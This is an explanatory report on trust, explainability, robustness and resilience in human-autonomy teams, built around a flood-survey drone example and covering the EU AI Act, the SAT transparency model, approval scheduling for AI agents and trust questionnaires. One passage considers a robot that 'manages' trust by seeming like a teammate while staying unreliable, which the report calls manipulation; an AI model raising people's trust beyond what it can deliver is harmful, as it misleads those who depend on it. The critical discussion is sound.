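# Explainability and trust in human-autonomy collaboration: how robustness and resilience requirements shape interface design

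## What trust, explanation, robustness and resilience mean

Human-autonomy collaboration is work that people share with machines able to plan and act for themselves. Drones and self-driving vehicles are familiar examples, but the machine may also be a monitor that raises alarms in a hospital ward or a program that edits software. The person mostly supervises and steps in when something goes wrong. Research on how to support that person comes from fields that developed separately. Human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, contributed the idea of trust in automation. Explainable AI, a branch of computer science, contributed methods for making a model's outputs understandable. Robustness and resilience come from engineering and safety research. All of these ideas apply to the design of the interface, which is the displays and controls through which a supervisor sees what the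 machine is doing and changes it.

Suppose an operator is supervising four drones that are surveying flood damage. The planning software proposes sending one of them up a river valley, the shortest way to the next village. Its map of restricted airspace is two hours old, and a rescue helicopter has since started working in the valley. The software hasn't failed in the ordinary sense, because the valley is the best route given that map. The operator has perhaps half a minute to accept the proposal, change it or look into it, while also watching the other three drones.

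### Automation, autonomy and the word "team"

Whether this planner counts as automation or autonomy depends on how much its designers decided in advance. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) describes automation as technology that does a narrow, well-defined job in a person's place, under conditions a designer or operator has fixed beforehand. Autonomy involves some authority to pursue a goal independently of human control, and some ability to handle situations outside the original design. A drone that turns for home whenever its battery drops below a set level is automated. Software that responds to the loss of one drone by dividing the remaining area among the other three, in a way nobody scripted, is closer to autonomy. An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. AI agents, which are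 language-model systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, are a recent example.

The line is not sharp, since machines run algorithms either way, and Lyons and colleagues accept that the distinction "lies in the eye of the human beholder". Their example is a pilot who sets an autopilot much as one picks a floor in an elevator, but who would recoil from flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases, but the pilot can more easily predict and check what the autopilot will do.

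A human-autonomy team consists of one or more people and one or more autonomous systems that depend on each other to do a task. Lyons and colleagues use a stricter definition. Besides interdependence, they require that the machine has real authority to act, that it communicates, that its messages let the person understand its intent, and that person and machine share a mental model, meaning a common picture of the task, the division of labour and the team's strengths and weaknesses. In the valley, the operator and the software no longer share that picture. The operator may have heard about the helicopter over the radio, but the software's map does not include it.

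Some researchers dislike the word "team" for people working with AI. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) object that the usual definitions require people to perceive the machine as a teammate, and so describe a computer as having human characteristics. Much of the research also does not fit those definitions. According to *Working with Agentic ‘Teammates’* (2026), Hughes and Habli reviewed 53 experiments and found that nearly half studied something closer to an assistant, with the user starting every action.

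*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports a more practical objection from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, that calling machines teammates blurs who is responsible for the outcome. He thinks designers would do better to build "supertools" that stay under human control. Lyons and colleagues cite research that gives this worry some support. People put more blame on robots the more autonomous the robots were, although a robot cannot be held responsible for a collision. Lyons and colleagues still defend the word, because people apply social habits to machines anyway and may coordinate more fluently when they do. In one study they describe, about a third of the workers already thought of their "intelligent" technology as a teammate. The word seems harmless as long as it means mutual dependence and does not imply that the machine has the standing of a colleague.

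### Explanations and the interface that carries them

Suppose the operator wants to know why the software chose the valley. People tend to call everything that might help her "explainability", which Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024) split into three layers in *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*. The first, model explainability, is whether the algorithm is simple enough to read directly, or whether another method can recover afterwards which inputs drove a result. AI researchers work on this layer and judge it by such things as the model's complexity and the accuracy and completeness of what they extract. The second is the explanation, which data scientists make from that material in words, pictures or speech, such as "valley route, eleven minutes shorter, no airspace restrictions". The third is the explainable interface, the part of the system that presents the machine's state,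 reasons and limits to a person and takes the person's corrections. Designers, developers and cognitive scientists build it for a specific task, and its evaluation focuses more on the people who use it and less on the model.

The valley route shows why these should be kept apart. An explanation could be faithful to the computation and still not help the operator see the problem, because the error was in the map rather than the computation. She needs to see the age of the map next to the route, and she needs a way to mark the valley as closed so that the software plans again. Better model explainability alone would provide neither. Researchers use "transparency" to mean how much of a system's plans, reasons, expected outcomes and uncertainty the interface shows, and they commonly divide it into levels.

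Transparency changes what people do. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment by Chien and colleagues in which compliance doubled when participants saw why a path planner proposed re-routing a drone. Higher compliance can do harm, though, because if the planner uses a two-hour-old map, more drones end up in the valley. An earlier correlation between participants' trust and their compliance also disappeared, which suggests that people's trust in a machine does not always predict how they use it.

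### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats the two separately. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a machine or another person. An operator who had time to check every route, or who lost nothing when one failed, would not need to trust the agent.

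Reliance is behaviour, seen in whether the operator accepts, checks, overrides or ignores the route. Trust is an attitude that shapes the operator's intention to rely on the system, but circumstances affect whether the operator acts on that intention. Lee and See point out that someone may trust an automated system and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, an operator who doubts the planner may accept its route because another drone is low on battery. Accepted routes are therefore poor evidence of trust, and a high score on a trust questionnaire does not reliably predict what the operator will do.

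A machine's trustworthiness is what it can do in the conditions at hand, and people have to infer it. Lee and See sort the evidence into performance (what the machine does, including its record), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A month of good routes is evidence of performance, but the operator learns little from it about how the machine handles an old map unless one of those routes used one. She can judge this better if she also knows where the map comes from and how often it is updated.

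When trust doesn't match trustworthiness, people can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See use Parasuraman and Riley's term "misuse" for relying on it too much. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is relying on automation too little, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Automation bias, which is closely related to misuse, is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite contrary evidence. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes a simulator experiment with 25 pilots that found both forms. Every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the other engine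 readings were normal. When the automation failed without raising an alert, the pilots missed the problem 55 per cent of the time.

The goal for designers is calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do in the conditions at hand, rather than more or less trust overall. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below. An interface that raises trust helps operators who distrust the system but harms those who already overtrust it. General wariness offers little protection against missing failures. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent.

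An operator whose trust is calibrated on average can still misjudge a particular case. If the planner is right nineteen times in twenty and she trusts it to exactly that degree, she will probably still send the drone up the valley. Lee and See therefore add two criteria. Resolution is how finely trust varies with differences in capability, and specificity is whether the operator trusts particular functions at particular times or the machine as a whole. In this example, she should trust the planner's arithmetic but doubt the map it is using this afternoon.

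Research on AI agents still uses this vocabulary. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, list miscalibrated trust among the main ways collaboration fails, with people either approving fluent output without checking it or abandoning an accurate system after one visible mistake. In a chain of agents, where one agent's output is the next one's input, an error can spread and grow, and the supervisor has trouble telling which part to distrust.

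### What automation leaves for people to do

Calibrated trust leads the operator to suspect the valley route, but she then has to act on that suspicion. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation itself makes this harder. She was writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, above all the abnormal conditions. Those are rare and hard, and automation has taken away the everyday work on which people learn to handle them.

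People who supervise an automatic system lose manual skill first. An expert who has spent years watching may control the process like a novice when she takes over, just when a fault calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, since people build it by acting and seeing the results. Supervisors also need a picture of the current state of the process, which takes time to form. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over from an automatic system immediately doesn't have that time, and the drone operator has thirty seconds. The first generation of supervisors can hide these problems because they used to do the job by hand, but later generations will not have those skills.

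Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Vigilance studies have shown that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Designers also install the computer because it does the job better than a person, and then ask a person to check it. Bainbridge concluded that the supervisor can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable, and cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules. The drone operator cannot recompute the route, but she can notice that the map is old if the screen shows its age.

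This argument rests partly on experiments and partly on anecdotes, such as one about a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual. Bainbridge proposed modest remedies. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was not possible. They could also be trained in general strategies, because people cannot rehearse faults that no one has foreseen. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

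### Robustness and resilience

Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing acceptably under the disturbances its designers anticipated. A planner that copes with headwinds, a lost satellite signal or a weak battery is robust to them. Resilience is the ability of people and machine together to notice, adapt to and recover from disturbances, including unanticipated ones. If the operator hears the helicopter on the radio, holds the drone short of the valley, corrects the map and lets the survey continue, the resilience comes from the operator and drone working together. This depends on directability, the operator's ability to redirect, limit or stop the system while it works. The approval prompt, a request for a person's permission before an AI agent carries out a single action, is a crude form of directability.

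Woods (2015) counted four meanings of "resilience" among engineers, one of which is simply robustness. He prefers to treat it as the opposite of brittleness, which *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016) describes as a rapid collapse of performance once events push a system beyond its boundaries. A more robust system can still be brittle in this sense. Designers could make the planner reject any map older than thirty minutes, which would remove that problem, but the next surprise would be a different one. *Resilience is a Verb* (2018) cites Carlson and Doyle's argument that systems robust to the disturbances they were designed for can be fragile to unexpected ones. On Woods's account, some ability to recognise when a plan no longer fits the situation has to exist beforehand, and in the valley only the operator has it.

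*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) also counts recovery as one kind of resilience, in which a person who takes advice from AI does worse when the advice turns bad and then returns to her earlier level. Liu warns against mistaking refusal for resilience. In data from an art task, the participants who held up best against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct. Similarly, an operator who rejected every route would avoid errors from old maps but would complete very little of the survey.

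The two requirements can conflict. The less often the planner fails, the less practice the operator gets and the less reason she has to look closely. Mica Endsley, known for her work on situation awareness, calls this the automation conundrum. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016) reports from her review of four decades of research that the more reliable and robust the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take over successfully. Bainbridge had described another mechanism, in which an automatic controller compensates for a developing fault and so conceals it until the trend is beyond control. She thought automatic systems should fail obviously, and she considered graceful degradation a problem for whoever is monitoring, though many engineers would call it a virtue.

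Bainbridge considered artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, but rejected the idea because they would stop trusting the system. Operators therefore need other ways to practise handling failures. Woods gives the example of companies with critical digital infrastructure that embrace small failures as chances to learn, even during important periods of operation. Researchers similarly use injected failures, which are faults introduced on purpose to see how a person or team responds. Concealment is more a matter of interface design. A screen that shows four drones on course looks the same whether all of them are cruising or one is using the last of its power against a headwind. A gauge of the remaining margin would give the operator time to prepare.

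## How a robustness or resilience requirement becomes a display or a control

The drone operator's screen has limited room, so a designer who wants to show the age of the airspace map needs a reason to include it and a way to tell whether it helped. Laws and standards give part of the reason, but they deal with oversight and robustness in general terms. Someone still has to work out what they mean for one operator who is managing four drones and has thirty seconds to act.

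### Where the requirements come from

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act affect interfaces, and both apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Examples in the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, include safety components in transport, AI in robot-assisted surgery and software that sorts job applications. The current wording of the article on human oversight, given in the Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to build such systems "with appropriate human-machine interface tools" so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch it for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

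Nearly all of these requirements describe what a person should be able to do and leave the designer to decide what goes on the screen. The most concrete item is the stop button, but the designer still has to decide what the system does when someone presses it, because it has to halt in a safe state. A drone that stops by hovering is safe over an empty field but dangerous in a valley where a helicopter is working.

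The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when the system interacts with people, and suggests backup or fail-safe plans as one means. This is mostly robustness in the engineer's sense, despite the word "resilient", because a designer can prepare a backup only for a failure she has thought of. The article sets no threshold for robustness and leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

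Article 14 brings in resilience in the wider sense by directing human oversight particularly at risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies these as the requirements of Articles 9 to 13 and Article 15, which run from risk management to cybersecurity. The overseer is therefore left with the risks that the rest of the Act did not remove. Bainbridge had earlier criticized a similar arrangement in process plants.

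*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticizes the duty to keep people aware of automation bias. It finds that the Act puts the burden on providers and concludes that this does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. That seems right in the valley example, where the operator could know all about automation bias and still have three other drones to watch and no date on the map.

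Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" that amended the Act in July, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. AI in products with their own EU safety legislation, such as medical devices and lifts, follows on 2 August 2028. Legislators attributed the new dates to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The dates are fixed and do not depend on when the standards appear (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). A system on the market before its date is exempt unless its maker changes the design significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

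The flood-survey planner may not fall under these articles. Aviation has separate legislation, and the amended law only obliges the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The regulation also counts software as a safety component only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, which excludes software that only optimises performance or assists the user. A module that keeps drones clear of helicopters would qualify, but the module that causes the danger in the valley by finding the shortest route might not.

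The nearest equivalent in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. Kong and colleagues summarise its qualities of trustworthy AI, which include resilience, explainability, transparency, reliability, safety, privacy and fairness. The framework also warns against assuming that AI systems are objective and free of error. Its list of qualities gives designers even less detail about what to put in an interface than Article 14 does.

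### What to show: the SAT model

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, is the best-known attempt to turn "transparency" into a specification. It builds on Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next. It sets out, in three levels, what a machine would have to show about itself to support each of these.

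Level 1 is the machine's current state, its goals and its proposed action. For the valley route, the screen might show that drone two is over the bridge and proposes to fly up the valley to the next village. Level 2 is the reasoning behind the proposal, including the constraints the software took into account. The operator would read that the valley is the shortest of three routes, the battery is sufficient and no restricted airspace lies in the way. Level 3 is the projected outcome, with the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of the projection, for example arrival in eleven minutes with a 95 per cent chance of completing the leg.

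All three levels could look reassuring while the drone flies towards a helicopter. The planner calculates its 95 per cent from the same two-hour-old map that produced the route, so the figure covers wind and battery but not the chance that the map is wrong. A machine can only report the uncertainty that its model represents. It would help the operator if level 2 read "no restricted airspace *as of two hours ago*". Designers can use the SAT model to decide which kinds of information to include, but someone still has to ask where each item came from and how old it is.

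In Endsley's theory the levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues do not require their levels to do so. They suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. Showing only those two is sensible for most decisions and would save the drone operator some reading, but it would also remove the line that gives the map's date.

Designers leave information out to limit workload, since each added item is more to read. Chen and colleagues recommend that the software do the harder calculations, such as the chance of success, and that designers combine several facts in one picture where they can. One display they reproduce uses the size and opacity of an icon to show a vehicle's time to target and its capabilities. This display belongs to a tradition called ecological interface design, in which the thickness, angle or colour of a line represents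 a property of the system, so that people can see the property without working it out.

Like Lee and See, Chen and colleagues aim for calibrated trust rather than more of it, so they judge an interface by what the operator does with good and bad proposals:

| The machine's proposal | The operator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts it | Proper use |
| Correct | Overrides it, or adjusts it wrongly | Disuse |
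| Wrong | Overrides it and corrects it | Proper disuse |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Misuse |
| Wrong | Overrides it but makes a different mistake | Error |

The last row is easy to overlook. An operator may rightly reject the valley route but then, in a hurry, send the drone over a ridge where it loses its radio link. Her trust is well calibrated, but the outcome is still bad because the interface helps her doubt the plan without doing much to help her make a better one. Researchers have since tested the SAT levels on operators of simulated mission planners.

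A later version of the model partly addresses the operator's side of the problem. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) argues that once machines act more like teammates than tools, transparency has to run in both directions. In the flood survey, this means the news of the helicopter has to reach the software as well. The paper describes three research programmes that applied the model to a robot that accompanies a squad, an agent that mediates between a person and several robots, and an agent that recommends plans.

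### Designing from what each side depends on

In Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw's approach to human-robot teamwork, which they call coactive design, the designer first works out where the person and the machine depend on each other. She breaks the job into steps and lists what each step requires, who could do it and who could help. Each dependence then needs three kinds of support. Observability means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state and knowledge. Predictability means that each can foresee the other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means that each can influence what the other does.

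The planner has the map and the operator has the radio, so neither can reliably do the step "make sure the route is clear" alone. Showing the map's date beside the route makes the planner observable, and giving the operator a way to close the valley makes it directable. For predictability, the operator also needs to know what the drone will do if they don't answer in time. An operator who is busy with another drone needs to act very differently depending on whether this one will wait or go ahead.

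If the operator only rejects the route for drone two, the planner may propose the same valley for drone three a minute later. If she marks the valley closed on the map, every later plan takes the closure into account. Chen and colleagues, drawing on related work, call this kind of control directability, which lets operators change a system's assumptions and guide its problem solving rather than only reject its answers. They also list interface features that let operators commit resources in stages and compare alternatives in a "what if" mode before choosing. With the first, she could send the drone to the mouth of the valley and have it hold there.

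Kong and colleagues report a similar list from the psychologist Gary Klein and his co-workers, who thought that people and machines working together need an agreement to act as a team, actions each side can predict, directability, and effort to keep their common ground up to date.

This kind of analysis finds only the dependencies that a designer can list beforehand, so it is better at addressing robustness than resilience. Controls that do not assume a particular fault, such as "hold position", "avoid this area" and "ignore this source", partly make up for this because they would help in situations the design team did not imagine.

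### From requirement to feature

The table below applies these principles to five requirements, mostly for the flood survey. Its entries are derived from the principles and have not themselves been tested in experiments. The last column proposes a test in which experimenters deliberately cause the failure.

| Requirement | Possible failure | Information needed | Control needed | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
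| Keep the survey reliable after sensor loss | Mud covers a camera and the software records the ground as empty | Which sensor has degraded, since when, and which results depend on it | Exclude the sensor; send another drone over the same ground | Cover a lens in mid-flight; time how long the operator takes to notice, and check whether she re-surveys the right area |
| Cope with unfamiliar conditions | The map is out of date, or the terrain is unlike any that the designers tested | Age and source of the inputs; how present conditions differ from tested ones | Correct the map; close an area; ask for a new plan | Add a hazard that the map lacks; count bad routes accepted and good routes refused |
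| Pursue the right goal | The planner maximises the area covered when the operator wants stranded people found | The goal in use and what the plan gives up for it | Change priorities for all drones at once | Change the mission by radio halfway; count the drones still working to the old goal |
| Stay safe after lost communication | A drone passes behind a ridge and the screen keeps showing its last position | Time since last contact; what the drone will do by itself, and when | Set the lost-link behaviour before take-off | Cut the link at various points; ask the operator where the drone is and what it will do next |
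| Prevent wrong irreversible actions | A drone drops its only medical kit at the wrong house, or an AI agent deletes the only copy of a file | What nobody can undo; the evidence for the target | Approval before the action; time to cancel | Put a plausible wrong target among correct ones; count the approvals |

The lost-link row is the only one in which the operator can do nothing after the failure, so the outcome depends entirely on how predictably the aircraft behaves and what she set up before take-off. The requirement in the unfamiliar-conditions row is the hardest to meet, because the machine must report how far conditions are from those it was built to handle, which it may not be able to judge.

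Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026), in *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability*, propose one way to approach the sensor and map problems. They design for search-and-rescue teams who wear headsets that lay digital information over their view, and who have no time to read explanations. Their software keeps a running reliability estimate for each source, such as a drone, a sensor or a teammate. It counts the reports that other sources confirmed (α), contradicted (β) or left uncertain (γ), and calculates

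reliability = α / (α + β + γ)

A camera with 16 confirmed reports, 2 contradicted and 2 uncertain scores 0.80. If mud then covers the lens and the next four reports are uncertain, the score drops to 0.67. The software could draw a coloured halo around the view or attach a small marker to the doubtful detection, and ask the wearer to confirm or override it. Users can set how cautiously the score moves and how much history it needs, and they can replace a score they think is wrong.

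The formula is easy to follow and sets a definite point at which the interface asks for help. However, the score changes slowly when a source has a long good record. An airspace map that was right on 95 of 100 occasions still scores 0.95 when a helicopter takes off and makes it out of date, a problem that a check on the map's age would catch. The evidence for the scheme is thin. In an earlier simulation, teams that chose more trusting settings had higher trust scores and decided faster, but the scores are calculated partly from those settings, so part of that result follows from the calculation. Those participants also received the scores mostly in speech or text, and Wilchek and colleagues leave open how best to show them in a headset.

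### Warning the operator or blocking the action

Most of the features above inform the operator and leave the decision to her. Kong and colleagues call it soft protection when the machine warns of a hazard and explains it, as when a car beeps as it drifts towards the next lane. In hard protection, the machine takes control and prevents the dangerous action, for example by steering the car back.

Soft protection fails when a person who has misread the situation overrides the warning. Hard protection doesn't depend on the person's understanding of the situation, but Kong and colleagues note that operators who don't know the system well may respond to its intervention in unexpected ways. A driver who feels the wheel turn by itself may steer against it. To address this, Kong and colleagues propose an interface through which people can share what they know about the situation and learn the limits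 of the machine's abilities.

Hard protection also works only if the machine identifies the danger correctly. A planner that rejects any command to enter restricted airspace won't keep a drone out of the valley if it is using the old map. If the map shows a closure that has since ended, the same rule will stop the operator from sending a drone to people who need it. Article 14 also calls for overseers to be able to disregard or reverse a high-risk system's output, which is hard to reconcile with a block that nobody can lift, at least where the block is itself the system's output.

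A legal rule, rather than a machine, can block a person's action. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, Article 14 forbids the user to act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law may make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The duty to be aware of automation bias works more like a warning, and legislators evidently did not think awareness was enough to protect against mistaken identification.

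It is reasonable for an interface to block an action when a mistake would be irreversible and the evidence of danger does not depend on the system that may be faulty, and to warn the operator in other cases. For example, a reading from a drone's own distance sensor is enough reason to block it from flying into a cliff. Requiring the operator to approve dropping the only medical kit is safer than letting the planner decide, but only if she looks at the target before approving the drop.

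### How often to ask

The table doesn't show when an AI agent should ask for approval. An agent may take thirty steps to book a trip or convert invoices into a spreadsheet. If it asks about every step, the person might as well do the work herself, and if it asks only at the end, an early mistake may have spoiled everything after it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice as a scheduling problem.

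Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use three commercial or open-source agents on five tasks, including travel planning, image editing and a cooking video game. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One agent let people take over its screen at any time, but six said they were still unsure when to look. When dealing with errors, participants tended to review the history from the start to confirm whether the work was right, diagnose where it had gone wrong, correct that step and have the agent redo what followed. The researchers call this pattern Confirmation-Diagnosis-Correction-Redo.

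Their model estimates how long a person and agent following this pattern will take, and places the checks to minimise the expected time to a correct result. The idea has a precedent in railway maintenance, where engineers weigh the cost of inspecting track against the cost of repairing it after a failure. An earlier model by Eric Horvitz weighed the value of a single interruption, but in a long task the steps depend on one another, and each unchecked step puts more work at risk.

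Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes in three domains. Each person tried both a schedule with intermediate checks and one with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54 per cent, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The comparison shows that some intermediate checks are better than none, but not how the model's schedule would do against a simple rule such as "ask every five steps".

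This report's own simplified example, which is not the model of Zhou and colleagues, shows why the best schedule lies between checking after every step and checking only at the end. An agent has 20 steps to do. Each takes one minute and independently goes wrong with probability *p*. After every *k* steps, a person spends half a minute checking the block. If anything in it is wrong, the agent redoes the whole block and the person checks it again, until it has no errors.

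One attempt at a block costs *k* + 0.5 minutes. It succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so on average the agent needs 1/(1 − *p*)^*k* attempts. With 20/*k* blocks, the expected time in minutes is

(20/*k*)(*k* + 0.5)/(1 − *p*)^*k*

| Steps between checks (*k*) | Expected minutes, *p* = 0.05 | Expected minutes, *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6 | 30.3 |
| 2 | 27.7 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 27.6 | 23.4 |
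| 5 | 28.4 | 23.1 |
| 10 | 35.1 | 23.2 |
| 20 | 57.2 | 25.1 |

When one step in 20 contains an error, checking after every four steps takes less than half as long as checking once at the end. When one step in 100 does, the best interval rises to between 5 and 10 steps, and waiting until the end adds almost no time. The best interval, *k*, is roughly the square root of the checking time divided by the error rate, so it doubles only when the error rate falls to a quarter. Zhou and colleagues justified frequent oversight with success rates of 30 to 60 per cent from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, and the best interval for a more reliable agent is longer.

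The example exaggerates the benefit. It halves the time, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured a saving of about an eighth. One likely reason is that their participants corrected the faulty step and kept the good work before it, while the example discards the whole block. The example also counts the agent's minutes and the person's as equal. At *p* = 0.05, the person spends about 10.5 minutes checking if she looks after every step, 3.1 minutes if she looks after every fourth step and 1.4 minutes if she looks only at the end. Someone with other work to do might prefer to check only at the end, even though the task takes longer overall, but nobody could really check twenty steps in the half minute that the example allows.

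The example's main assumption is that checks catch every error. In experiments, people often miss errors when they check, and a missed error stays in the finished work regardless of the number of prompts before it. Redoing a block also doesn't undo a step that sent an email or deleted a file. Such steps need their own prompt just before they happen, regardless of the schedule.

### Keeping trust sufficient for the task

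The designs so far adapt what the machine shows or when it asks. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) propose that a robot should also adapt its behaviour to how much its human teammates trust it. They are interested in search and rescue, where a crew may meet a robot for the first time in an emergency. They aim for "trust satisficing", which means keeping trust good enough for the task without trying to maximise it.

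Before the mission, the crew fill in a short survey, learn how the robots make decisions and where they may fail, and agree on who controls what in which circumstances. During the mission, the system estimates trust from signs such as how often people override a robot, how closely they watch it and whether they delegate work to it, then compares the estimate with what the current task requires. An unreliable drone near civilians requires much more trust than a slow rover mapping an empty building. When trust falls short, or is about to, the robot can try to raise it by explaining itself, apologising, staying close or doing its next job well. Alternatively, the team can lower the robot's autonomy and let a person take over, so that the task requires less trust. If people trust the robot too much, it can lower their trust by warning them of its limits.

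This is an outline, and Webb and Hunt say that the measures behind it need more research. They report mixed results for repairing trust with apologies, denials, explanations and promises, with none clearly better than the rest. In their own experiment, 22 participants each worked with two robots, and changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. A correlation in such a small group is far from enough evidence for a robot to act on safely.

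A more basic objection is that managing someone's trust can become manipulation. Webb and Hunt use the phrase "trust manipulation strategies" in passing. In their experiment they deliberately interrupted communication with the robots, and one participant said afterwards, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." The participant had good reason to trust the robot less. If the robot later regained that trust by moving in step with the person, while the radio link stayed as unreliable as before, the person would trust it more although it was no more trustworthy, and would lose the wariness that might save them next time.

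Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned harmful manipulation and deception by AI. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Legal 500. A rover that apologises is unlikely to break the ban, but a robot that persuades a firefighter to rely on it where it is known to fail would come closer. Designers can more usefully ask whether the robot's action gives the person accurate information about what it can do in the present conditions, and whether the action would still work if the person knew the reason for it. A warning about a weak radio link meets both tests, as does an honest explanation of a mistake, but standing nearby to seem like part of the team may not.

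Lowering the robot's autonomy avoids most of these problems, because it changes how much trust the task needs without changing the person's opinion of the robot. Webb and Hunt give this approach a central place, and they argue that people should in any case make the decisions that depend on values, such as whether to break off a search to help a civilian. But it gives the operator more work when things are already going badly, and she may be out of practice at doing that work by hand.

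## How trust is measured: questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals

Webb and Hunt's robot would need a running estimate of how much its teammates trust it. A designer who adds the map's date to the drone operator's screen also needs to estimate trust, to find out whether the change brought the operator's trust closer to what the planner can do. Researchers can't observe trust directly, so they infer it from people's answers to questions, from how people use the machine, or from bodily signals such as heart rate and brain activity.

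Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found thirty such measures in published experiments. They sorted the measures using a model of trust in organisations by Mayer and co-workers. In this model, a person who judges someone trustworthy is more willing to trust them, and weighs that willingness against the risk before acting. Questionnaires mostly record opinions and willingness, whereas a log of accepted routes records actions, so the two can disagree without either being faulty.

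### Questionnaires

The published questionnaire that researchers use most often has 12 statements and originated in a report for the US Air Force. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, based it on people's judgements of words, whereas earlier questionnaires had started from theories of what trust consists of. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English described trust and distrust in writing and judged whether words from dictionaries and older questionnaires were related to trust. The researchers dropped words that most of the students found irrelevant and ambiguous ones such as "assertion", which some connected with trust and others with distrust. Next, 120 students rated how closely each of 96 words related to trust or distrust. In the last round, participants judged how similar pairs of words were.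 A cluster analysis, which groups words that people judge to be similar, produced 12 clusters, and the researchers wrote a statement for each.

Respondents rate statements such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system". Other items cover the system's reliability, its integrity and the chance that using it will do harm. Researchers can report trust and distrust separately, or reverse the scores on the distrust items and combine all 12 items into one score.

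The single number treats distrust as low trust. Jian and colleagues had some evidence for this, because the closer people rated a word to trust, the further they rated it from distrust, with correlations of about −0.95. But that finding is about what words mean, and it doesn't show that someone who trusts a machine has no distrust of it. The drone operator might trust the planner's arithmetic and distrust its map, and so agree strongly with both kinds of statement. Once the researcher reverses her answers about distrust, she gets much the same middling score as someone with no opinion. Kohn and colleagues cite studies in which answers about trust and distrust formed separate factors, although most questionnaires still measure them on a single scale.

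An expert review in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), part of a catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction research, also raises doubts about how the scale was developed. Participants rated single words, but the finished scale consists of sentences. The original study did not report how the words became sentences, and it is unclear whether anyone tested the sentences as items. The reviewers also think that the clusters behind the items match those for trust between people rather than trust in machines. That might explain why a questionnaire about automation has an item on deceit.

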